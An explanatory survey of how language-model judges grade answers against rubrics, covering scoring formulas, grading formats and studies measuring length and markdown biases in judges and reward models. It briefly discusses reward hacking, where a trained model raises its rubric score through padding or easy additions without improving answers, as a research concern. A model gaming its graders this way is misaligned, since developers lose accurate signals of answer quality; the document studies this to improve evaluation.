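# Length, formatting and confident-tone biases in reasoning models that grade against rubrics

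## How a reasoning model grades an answer against a rubric

Many questions people ask language models have no single correct answer. A request for medical advice, for example, can have many acceptable answers, so a program cannot grade them against an answer key. Developers still need to grade such answers to compare models and train new ones. Human graders are too slow and expensive for the number of answers involved, so models do most of the grading.

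Reward models are the older tool for grading answers. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, with no stated criteria or explanation. A judge, which papers on training often call a verifier or a grader, is a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and an instruction to grade. Strong models prompted this way agree well with human preferences, which according to *RubriX* (2026) has made them the default evaluators of open-ended text. However, the format of the prompt and the position of the options can shift their judgements. A reasoning judge writes out a chain of reasoning before it gives its verdict.

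A rubric defines a good answer in advance, so the judge doesn't have to work out a definition for itself. The word comes from educational measurement, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). For language models, it usually means a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each a checkable statement that the judge marks as met or not met. Experts write some rubrics by hand, and models generate others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to generate rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions from a reference answer to each question.

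One question is about the solubility of boric acid in ethanol and in benzene. Its rubric has seven criteria. An answer earns 5 points for naming the right solvent, 5 for explaining the role of polarity, 4 for each of three other chemistry criteria, and 2 for extra examples. It loses 1 point for a particular misconception about ionic compounds.

### From the prompt to the verdicts

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints the full instruction given to its judges. The judge receives the user's prompt, the answer and the numbered criteria. Before any score is calculated, it must write a short explanation and then a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. A criterion with several parts is met only if all of them hold, but the answer need not include every example that a criterion lists after a phrase like "such as".

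When a criterion describes something undesirable, the judge must still report whether it is true of the answer, not whether the answer is good. The instruction gives the example "Is overly verbose", for which the correct verdict on a concise answer is false, the good outcome. A judge that mistakenly marks the criterion true to reward a concise answer will record that answer as verbose.

A language model generates text in order, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes several variants of the same single-criterion prompt, including a verdict alone, a verdict followed by a brief justification, and a score from 0 to 10 for partial satisfaction. A reasoning model reasons before producing any of this output, and developers can often set how much reasoning it does.

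*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric grading, describes the evidence that reasoning improves verdicts as mixed and treats reasoning as an option to tune. A later paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), compared three inexpensive language-model judges, which reason before they answer, with two classifiers that return only probabilities. On the cases where one classifier, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%. Higher reasoning effort did not change the conclusion. The experiment did not isolate errors due to length or formatting, but its results make it hard to argue that reasoning alone keeps a judge from making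 the same mistakes as simpler graders.

### From the verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalised weighted sum. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

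The denominator contains only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The clip turns any negative result into 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine, calls this additive aggregation the standard choice. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses the same rule, with weights between −10 and +10.

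In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) evaluate their own company's medical assistant. One of their HealthBench examples, which has four criteria, shows how the formula works. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that will not stop. The assistant recommends fluids and factor replacement, but it gives no dose and does not tell the clinician to call for help. The table shows the verdicts on that answer and on two imagined versions that each add only a sentence telling the clinician to call the emergency team.

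| Criterion | Points | Original answer | Call for help in the last sentence | Call for help in the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met | not met | met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met | not met | not met |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | met | met | met |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | not met | not met | not met |
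| Sum of points | | −3 | 7 | 17 |
| Score (sum ÷ 25, clipped) | | 0 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The original answer comes to −3/25, or −0.12, which clipping raises to 0. If it had also left out the fluids, it would have come to −0.40 and still scored 0, so the score cannot separate a bad answer from a worse one. The second criterion has a negative weight, but it penalizes an omission, so an answer avoids the penalty by including an extra sentence.

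Other papers treat negative weights differently. The formula in Mahmoud and colleagues pays an answer for each fault that it avoids:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

With the same verdicts, the three answers in the table now score 7/35, 17/35 and 27/35, or 0.20, 0.49 and 0.77. The order stays the same, but the original answer no longer scores 0. Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic by rewording each fault as a virtue ("avoids misinformation") with a positive weight. The two formulas give the same score when every weight is positive, as in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models on. The first formula would divide by zero for a rubric with only penalties. For such a rubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* starts the score at 1 and subtracts from there.

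### Three grading formats

A grader who has a rubric and a judge can still put the question in several ways.

A judge can grade each criterion in a separate call that contains only the prompt, the answer and that criterion, so a rubric of 14 criteria needs 14 calls. The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human raters since 1920. A good impression of one quality raises the marks for unrelated ones. Separate calls stop the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the judge still receives the whole answer each time, so its length and layout can affect every verdict.

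The judge can also read the whole rubric in one call and return a verdict for each item. The formula then adds up the verdicts as before. The instruction described above uses this format.

In one method, the judge reads the criteria and their importance, then gives a single overall score, say from 1 to 10. It decides how much each criterion should count without using a formula. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, to distinguish it from explicit aggregation, which sums separate verdicts.

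The two formats that return separate verdicts seem to produce similar results. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each criterion in isolation on a medical sample, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language-model judges both ways on about 5,000 answer-criterion pairs, and the choice of format changed the numbers but none of their conclusions.

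A judge can also weigh the criteria itself and give a single overall score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, but the judge in their training runs, GPT-4o-mini, had to open its reply with the rating and so wrote no reasoning first, which makes the result weak evidence about reasoning judges. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a finding that judges with a detailed rubric and one overall mark can beat criterion-by-criterion judges where completeness matters, because splitting the task makes a global omission harder to notice. The drawback of a single score is that nobody can look up which criterion produced it. If a judge gives a 9 to a well-presented answer that deserved a 7, there is no verdict on an individual criterion to dispute.

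### What counts as surface bias

A judge has a surface bias if the length, formatting or tone of an answer changes its verdict when the relevant content is the same. One can test for this by changing only the surface of an answer and grading it again against the same criterion. If the haemophilia answer recommends fluids in a plain sentence, it still recommends them when that sentence appears under a bold heading or after two paragraphs of repetition, so the verdict on fluids should not change.

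What counts as "relevant" depends on the criterion. Moving the call for help from the last sentence to the first raised the imagined answer's score from 0.28 to 0.68 without changing the wording of the advice. This isn't bias, because the criterion covers where the call appears. Tone can also be relevant. HealthBench includes criteria that reward suitable hedging, and an answer without those hedges should fail them.

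The test also needs a baseline, because judges do not always give the same answer the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows one way to set it. The paper edits a model's answers to 300 clinical cases in controlled ways and records how the reward changes. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point. Naming a concrete item without analysing it moved the reward by 7.3 points, well above that baseline. However, the second result is not evidence of surface bias, because the edit adds content of a kind that the rubric gives credit for whether or not it helps the patient.

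A correlation between length and score cannot replace this test. For the question about boric acid, the dataset's reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. Under the first formula, it would earn 5 of the 24 positive points, or about 0.21. A four-paragraph answer that also explained polarity and gave the examples could earn all 24. If a judge that never made mistakes graded a few hundred such pairs, length would correlate strongly with score. The longer answers would deserve their higher scores because the question asked for reasoning and examples.

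The correlation can also hide a bias towards length. If the long answers in a sample are weaker, a judge that favours length will raise their scores to the level of the rest, and the correlation will be near zero. Differences between prompts can also mislead. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts and training stages, answers that met more of the rubric appeared to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, a pattern that arises from mixing unlike groups, here easy and hard prompts, and they compare answers within each prompt instead.

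### Why rubrics should help, and where surface can still enter

The case for rubrics rests partly on the record of reward models, which Gunjal and colleagues say tend to overfit to superficial features such as response length and formatting quirks. A single score for overall quality can reflect anything that correlated with human preference in the training data. A rubric criterion is much narrower, such as whether an answer mentions fluid resuscitation. A reader can check that and reach a definite answer, which a table of contents or a confident opening should not affect.

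*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) says rubric items should be objective and atomic, meaning that each covers a single aspect of quality, partly because undeserved credit does more harm in training than credit wrongly withheld. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, adds that the score on one item should not depend on the others. It also states that forcing the judge to reply in a fixed data format reduces verbosity bias, but it relies on work from 2023 for this claim. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as less prone than reward models to over-optimisation, or reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving the answers.

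Direct evidence that rubrics reduce biases such as a preference for long answers is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes 3,027 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer that clinicians had approved with a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. At every size, judges with a rubric picked the better answer more often than judges without one, and the smallest judges improved most. But the changes to the copies affected accuracy, completeness, structure and tone, so a judge could improve on this test by detecting missing facts while still favoring long answers as much as before.

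The argument about narrow questions also covers only the verdict, which is one of the places where surface features can affect a rubric score. They affect the verdict when thorough-looking surrounding text leads the judge to credit a fact that the answer doesn't contain.

Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a rubric's phrasing and formatting can also affect scores, because rubrics are natural-language texts. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a generic criterion that the answer "provides sufficient detail where needed". The judge has to decide how much detail is sufficient, and the answer's length is the most readily available evidence. Other criteria explicitly require a format, so a judge that rewards that format is applying the rubric correctly.

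Finally, the weighted sum can favour longer answers even when every criterion is clear and every verdict is correct. A longer answer has more opportunities to meet criteria, especially presence-based ones, which reward including something, rather than absence-based ones, which penalise errors and unwanted content. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however easy it is to meet, so an answer can make up for one serious omission with several easy additions.

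Mahmoud and colleagues separate the judge's errors from the rubric's faults with two comparisons. First, they have the judge used in training and a panel of three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubric, and they attribute the difference to the weaker judge. Then they ask strong judges to compare answers with and without the rubric. Where the two preferences differ, they look for the cause in what the rubric rewards. The second comparison needs more care than the first, since a judge without a rubric may have surface biases of its own.

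## Does length sway a judge's verdict?

Before grading against rubrics became common, researchers had noticed that longer answers get higher scores. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated the correlation between answer length and reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues, who created the MT-Bench set of conversation prompts, and Saito and colleagues, who studied preference labels produced by language models, described a similar tendency in early judges. This tendency to prefer the longer of two answers, whatever their quality, is usually called verbosity bias.

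The tendency is easy to reproduce in reward models. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the same questions normally, with a request to be brief, and with a request to cover every relevant aspect. Ten commonly used reward models all scored the brief answers lowest and the detailed answers highest. In nine of the ten, the brief answers lost more than the detailed answers gained, compared with the normal answers. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since a brief answer may leave out something the reader wanted.

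### Length and information

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They start from the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a test model's answer to a baseline model's answer. Write $z_m$ and $z_b$ for the two answers to a prompt $x$, and $Q(z \mid x)$ for the quality that the judge sees in an answer. Then

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q(z_m \mid x) > Q(z_b \mid x)\}\big], \qquad Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

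$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, which an answer can have at any length. $H$ is information mass, which Hu and colleagues measure as the answer's conditional entropy given the prompt, or roughly how much the text adds beyond what the prompt made predictable. Repeating a paragraph doesn't change $H$, but writing a new one raises it.

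They tested the two components separately on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as both the baseline and the judge. To test desirability, they held information mass roughly constant and changed other qualities of the answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the longer version's win rate against the original was below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, so length alone did not determine GPT-4's verdicts.

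In a test of information mass, GPT-4 judged brief and detailed answers against normal ones. It preferred the detailed answer to the normal one in 65.8% of cases, and the brief answer to the normal one in 16.0%. Answers written with a short instruction to be richly detailed, relevant and logical won 70.2% of comparisons with GPT-4's own normal answers. The same instruction raised the win rates of three other models by 20 to 23 percentage points on average across six datasets.

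Human raters judged these answers much as GPT-4 did, choosing the detailed ones 61.6% of the time and the brief ones 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 chose the detailed answers about four percentage points more often than people did and the brief ones about five points more often, so people shared most of its preference for detail.

This account's weak point is that entropy does not measure usefulness. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that extending an answer can inflate its information mass. In their example, the question is whether a tweet is offensive, which needs only a short reply. GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant discussion, while people preferred the more concise answer. The formula is also an assumption, because the experiments confirm that each component moves the win rate in the expected direction but don't establish that the two add up.

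Rubric grading makes it especially important to distinguish information from padding. New information can properly earn more points, but a judge has a surface bias if padding changes its verdict on the content.

### Padding one of two equal answers

Soumik (2026) tested padding more directly in *Judging the Judges*. The study compares five judges run between April and June 2025, so they are well behind the strongest current models.

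Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 50 "expansion pairs" from questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each pair consists of a base answer and an expanded version, which was meant to add elaboration without new facts. The base answers average 64 words and the expansions 178. Since the content is supposed to be the same, an unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Soumik scores each judge as

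$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter answer})$$

The score runs from −1 to +1, and a tie counts for neither side. On 50 pairs, a score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one.

Another 25 "truncation pairs" test whether a judge recognises the more complete answer. Each pair contains a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off at a sentence boundary after about 40% of its length, so the judge should choose the longer text.

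The table gives Soumik's results. The first three columns of figures show the preference for length on the expansion pairs under three prompts. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer on the truncation pairs under the plain prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Step-by-step analysis and general rubric | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
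| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Under the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers. The other results are less certain. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error can reach ±0.28, so the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 is a surplus of only six pairs and could easily be due to chance.

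The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the intended expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the pairs the longer answer is the original rather than a padded copy.

A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1.00 on the truncation pairs, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a judge is free of length bias. High accuracy is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, because it rules out the possibility that their near-neutral scores on the expansion pairs came from ignoring completeness altogether.

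### Reasoning and a general rubric did not remove the preference

In Soumik's results, four of the five judges shifted towards the longer answer when the prompt required them to analyse both answers step by step and score them on stated criteria before giving a verdict. GPT-4o shifted the most, from −0.04 to +0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change.

The prompt in the next column adds a general rubric. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, then gives a separate verdict that isn't calculated from those scores. Compared with the plain prompt, the same four judges again leaned more towards longer answers. They did so even though Soumik ran the combined prompt twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and counted any disagreement as a tie, which should pull the length-bias scores towards zero.

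The rubric seems to have made little difference. Adding it to the step-by-step analysis changed no judge's result by more than 0.10, which is well within the margin of error. Changes this small can't confirm that criteria such as "completeness" and "reasoning depth" reward longer answers, even though they sound as if they would.

To explain why analysis increases the preference for length, Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. Another possibility is that analysis discourages ties. On Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, Claude declared a tie in 24% of cases under the plain prompt and in 4% after step-by-step analysis. A judge that picks a winner between two equal answers has to find some difference, and length is an obvious one. But fewer ties cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o declared more ties after analysis,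 11% compared with 4%, and its preference for length still grew.

The combined prompt improved agreement with human raters on those MT-Bench pairs, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a developer who chooses a judging prompt by its agreement with people may end up with a judge that favours length more than before. The results from Hu and colleagues suggest this could happen partly because people often favour the more detailed answer too.

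### Measuring length bias on ordinary answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found far less cause for concern about length. They audited 21 judges from nine providers, some released as recently as March 2026, on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers that human experts had compared. The answers were unpadded and differed in content, quality and length at once, as answers from different models normally do.

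The audit presents each pair in both orders and measures verbosity bias as a Pearson correlation:

$$r = \text{corr}\big(\text{len}(A) - \text{len}(B),\ \text{verdict}\big)$$

The correlation $r$ is zero if the verdicts have no linear relationship with length, and positive if the judge tends to choose the longer answer and does so more often as the difference in length grows. Of the 21 judges, GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, at 0.0103, and most were below 0.005.

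Norman and colleagues contrast these results with studies from 2023, which they say attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to style and length. They conclude that people validating judges with standard pairwise prompts no longer need to make verbosity bias their main focus. They don't claim that the problem is solved, and they warn against generalising because they used only one prompt template and one way of measuring the bias.

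The differences between the 21 judges mean very little, because with 2,391 pairs the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, larger than any correlation in the audit. None of these judges showed a detectable linear relationship between length and verdict on these answers.

### How both results can be true

All five of Soumik's judges are also in the audit, but the two sets of results differ on which judge favours length most. Llama 3.3 had the strongest preference for length on the expansion pairs, but its correlation in the audit was only 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers on the expansion pairs, but had the highest correlation of the five in the audit, at 0.0035.

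Both measures run from −1 to +1, but their values can't be compared directly. Soumik's score is the difference between two proportions, calculated on pairs that should differ only in length. The audit's correlation measures how closely length tracks the verdict across answers that also differ in other ways.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a judge uses length only to decide between equally good answers. In 900 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, one answer is clearly better, and it is the longer one half the time. In the other 100, the answers are equally good, and the judge favours the longer one at Llama's rate of +0.44. Across all 1,000 pairs, the judge would choose the longer answer 44 more times than the shorter one. The correlation between the verdict and which answer is longer would be about 0.04, and probably lower if calculated from the size of the length difference, as in the audit.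 In a sample of 2,391 pairs, 0.04 is only about twice the standard error.

Soumik's test can therefore detect a length preference that acts only when answers are otherwise equal. The audit can detect whether length correlates strongly with verdicts overall on ordinary answers, but a correlation between length and score can neither prove a bias nor rule one out.

The near-zero values are still a little puzzling. The judges agreed with the experts on between 79% and 85% of the pairs in which the experts had a preference. If the experts had favoured detailed answers as strongly as the human raters in Hu and colleagues' study did, that agreement alone should have made the judges' verdicts correlate with length. Perhaps length and quality were nearly unrelated in the MT-Bench pairs, or perhaps the measure is not sensitive enough to detect the relationship.

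Which result matters more depends on the use. A test on ordinary answers is more informative for ranking models on those answers, but finding out whether a model could raise its score by adding filler requires a test that adds filler.

The audit is also weak evidence about reasoning judges, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. They did this to make the judges comparable and to keep long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. For example, they set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to none and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. They note that the results could change with reasoning enabled.

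### Turning reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared judging with and without an explicit reasoning stage, which the audit did not do. They ran three small Qwen 3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) in both modes, with the same content in the judging prompt.

They first measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that gives each prompt a better "chosen" answer and a worse "rejected" one. The judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in each of the benchmark's four categories.

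| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, direct verdict | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B, explicit reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B, direct verdict | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B, explicit reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B, direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B, explicit reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about ten points at every model size, averaged over the four categories. The gain was largest where the judge could work out which answer was right, as in the Reasoning category. Even with reasoning, the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing.

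The length test used only the 4B model and only pairs with verifiable answers. Another model lengthened the rejected answer in each pair by adding relevant but redundant sentences. It was told not to add new information or change the style, so the worse answer became longer but no better.

The judge's consistency on these pairs was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Consistency varied widely by category, rising from 88.3% to 95.1% in the Reasoning category and from 59.5% to 71.9% in Chat Hard.

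Some of those failures are probably noise, since the models used random sampling and could give different verdicts on identical inputs. To get a rough estimate of that noise, we can use another test in the same paper, in which Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the judge's prompt, such as a remark that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. With reasoning on, consistency in this test was 96.6% in the Reasoning category, close to the 95.1% for padding. In Chat Hard it was 89.1%, 17 points higher than for padding. Without reasoning, the Chat Hard gap was 25 points. The two tests didn't use exactly the same items, but the comparison suggests that padding itself changed verdicts mainly where the better answer was hard to identify.

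The paper's text describes these percentages as consistency, but the table caption refers to accuracy, so it is unclear which they measure. If they measure accuracy, padding hardly affected the direct judge, which scored 60.1% on the full, unpadded Chat Hard category and 59.5% on the padded pairs. The reasoning judge dropped more, from 78.8% to 71.9%. The reasoning judge scored higher on the padded pairs under either interpretation, but the claim that reasoning made it more resistant to length is supported only if the percentages measure consistency.

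### Why reasoning helped in one test and not in another

Soumik's judges mostly favoured longer answers more strongly after step-by-step analysis, while Jayarao and colleagues' Qwen judge handled padded answers better with reasoning. The two studies used different models and different forms of reasoning. Soumik asked for analysis in the prompt, whereas Jayarao and colleagues switched on a reasoning stage that the model was trained to use.

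The correct verdict also differed between the tests. Jayarao and colleagues padded a worse answer, so a judge that found the error had a good reason to reject it, whatever its length. Soumik compared two answers with the same content, so there was no error to find and the right verdict was a tie. Careful analysis helps a judge find a real difference in quality, but it may not help when there is none, and it could lead the judge to describe the extra text as depth. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the results of both.

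If it is right, the gain from reasoning does little to predict how a judge will treat two correct answers of different lengths. This case matters in practice because the answers good models give are often all broadly correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, still scored +0.40 on Soumik's expansion pairs.

### What these tests imply for rubric grading

None of these length tests used criteria written for the individual prompt. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an overall preference, Norman and colleagues used one pairwise template for every question, and Soumik used a rubric with the same five criteria throughout.

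Jayarao and colleagues came closest to testing whether telling a judge to ignore length works. They used 23 rubrics for different parts of RewardBench, and the ones for chat questions explicitly told the judge to ignore length. When the 4B model gave direct verdicts, the rubrics raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 68.9% on Chat Hard and from 84.2% to 95.3% on Safety, where they helped more than reasoning did. But the padding test used the baseline prompt, which had no rubric, so it didn't test the instruction.

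All four studies also asked the judge to choose between two answers. A rubric judge usually sees one answer and decides whether it meets a criterion, so there is no shorter answer beside it to make its length stand out. Llama's +0.44 therefore doesn't mean that padding could sway 44% of its rubric verdicts.

The studies suggest that vague criteria, such as one that asks for "sufficient detail", are most at risk. In Soumik's test, length swayed some judges when the content gave them no reason to prefer either answer, and a vague criterion is the nearest equivalent in rubric grading. The risk to vague criteria is an inference from pairwise tests.

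A simple, direct test would be to pad the answer to the haemophilia case, using the instruction from Jayarao and colleagues, and have a reasoning judge grade the original and padded versions several times against the same rubric. Paraphrases of the same length as the original would be the baseline. Criteria about length itself, such as "Is overly verbose", would need to be handled separately.

The direction of any changes in the verdicts would matter as much as their number. Suppose the padded answer contains a long passage on the importance of correct dosing but never gives a dose. If the judge marks the dosing criterion as met, it has given credit for a missing fact. The judge might also make the opposite error and overlook the recommendation for fluids once it is surrounded by filler. If both errors were equally common and the criteria carried similar weights, the average score would hardly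 change, even though the judge was making more mistakes. An experiment of this kind would therefore have to report individual verdicts as well as total scores.

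## Does formatting sway a judge's verdict?

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because removing bold type or list markers leaves the words unchanged, while lengthening an answer can add information. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and six smaller models that score or compare answers. For each formatting pattern, such as bold text, the study paired 200 answers containing the pattern with copies that had it removed. It then measured how often each grader preferred the formatted version, counting a tie as half a win. A grader with no formatting bias would score 50%.

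GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with bold text 89.5% of the time and the copy with a list 75.8% of the time. Two widely used reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, chose bold text in 95.5% and 98% of cases, but one of the seven graders chose it only 37.5% of the time.

These graders are now outdated, but two of the findings are relevant to rubrics. ArmoRM, which scores several attributes of an answer separately, had almost no preference for lists (50.5%) despite its extreme preference for bold. In most existing preference datasets, preferred answers contained more formatting than rejected ones, but the difference was smaller in UltraFeedback, whose labels came from averaging GPT-4's ratings of each answer on four named qualities. Grading qualities separately may therefore have reduced some format preferences, but it didn't remove them all.

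### What it cost to correct reward models

Zhang and colleagues also tried to train the preference out of a reward model. They split the reward into a quality part $r_A$ and a formatting part $r_D$, and added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = |\rho(r_A, n)| - \rho(r_D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. Minimising this term pushes the correlation between the quality score and formatting towards zero.

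The first version of the correction lowered the preference for bold from 89.0% to 56.0%, but it also lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories, with Chat falling from 98.3% to 84.2%. Bold text was rare in the training data, so many batches gave an unreliable correlation or none at all. Grouping the training pairs by whether they contained bold text, and skipping the correction for those that didn't, lowered the preference to 54.5% and kept Chat accuracy at 98.0%, while the other categories scored slightly higher than before. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists worked worse, because it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

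In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried to correct reward models without retraining them. They looked for neurons whose activity tracked five surface features, including bold markers and paragraph breaks, and fixed those neurons at their median values while the model scored answers. The method changed fewer than 2% of the neurons, but it did little to reduce the preference for bold text. When one corrected model labelled preference data, the winning answer had more bold text in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 65.3% before the correction. For the other model, the figure rose from 67.1% to 68.3%.

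Larger reward models have this problem too. Shinoda and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in December 2025. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, the model picked the better answer in 92.8% of pairs when that answer had the more elaborate style and in 52.4% when the worse answer did.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik made the most direct comparison for language-model judges, testing the same five judges for formatting as for length. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content. One version was plain prose and the other used markdown, which marks headings, bold text and lists with symbols such as asterisks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. As in the length test, a score of 0 means no preference. A positive score means the judge preferred markdown.

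The table also includes two of the five topics and a check on 30 of the pairs, in which two people chose the version they would rather read and use.

| Judge | All questions | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% | 17% |
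| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% | 40% |
| Human annotators | – | – | – | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five judges clearly favoured markdown. Claude showed no reliable preference about length, yet it chose markdown in every mathematics comparison. Soumik concludes that every judge's preference for formatting exceeds its preference for length, but Llama's preference for longer answers (+0.44) was stronger than its preference for markdown (+0.40).

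Step-by-step analysis seemed to reduce the preference for formatting, although it had made most judges favour length more. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude's from +0.68 to +0.49. With the combined prompt, which includes the general rubric, the scores rose again to +0.74 and +0.73. The rubric's clarity criterion may be responsible, since a judge could easily associate clarity with headings and lists, but nobody tested this. Changes of this size are also close to the margin of error for 50 questions. The scores are still clearly high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning doesn't eliminate the preference.

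### Is readability part of quality?

A preference for markdown is a bias only if the formatting doesn't make the answer better. Numbered steps, for example, may well help someone following installation instructions. The human check was meant to settle whether the formatting helps, and Soumik reads the gap between people and judges as evidence of bias.

The sample is very small, however. The two annotators were Soumik, who chose markdown 63% of the time, and a volunteer, who chose it 50% of the time. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. A third person's answers were excluded because that person had picked the first option every time. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% average at about 13 percentage points, assuming all 60 choices are independent. Even at the top of that range, 70%, people would choose markdown much less often than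 Claude or the two Gemini models did.

Llama's 73% understates its preference for formatting, because the judges could declare a tie and Llama did so on about a quarter of the pairs. It chose prose only once in 30. GPT-4o's split of 53% to 40% was close to the human one.

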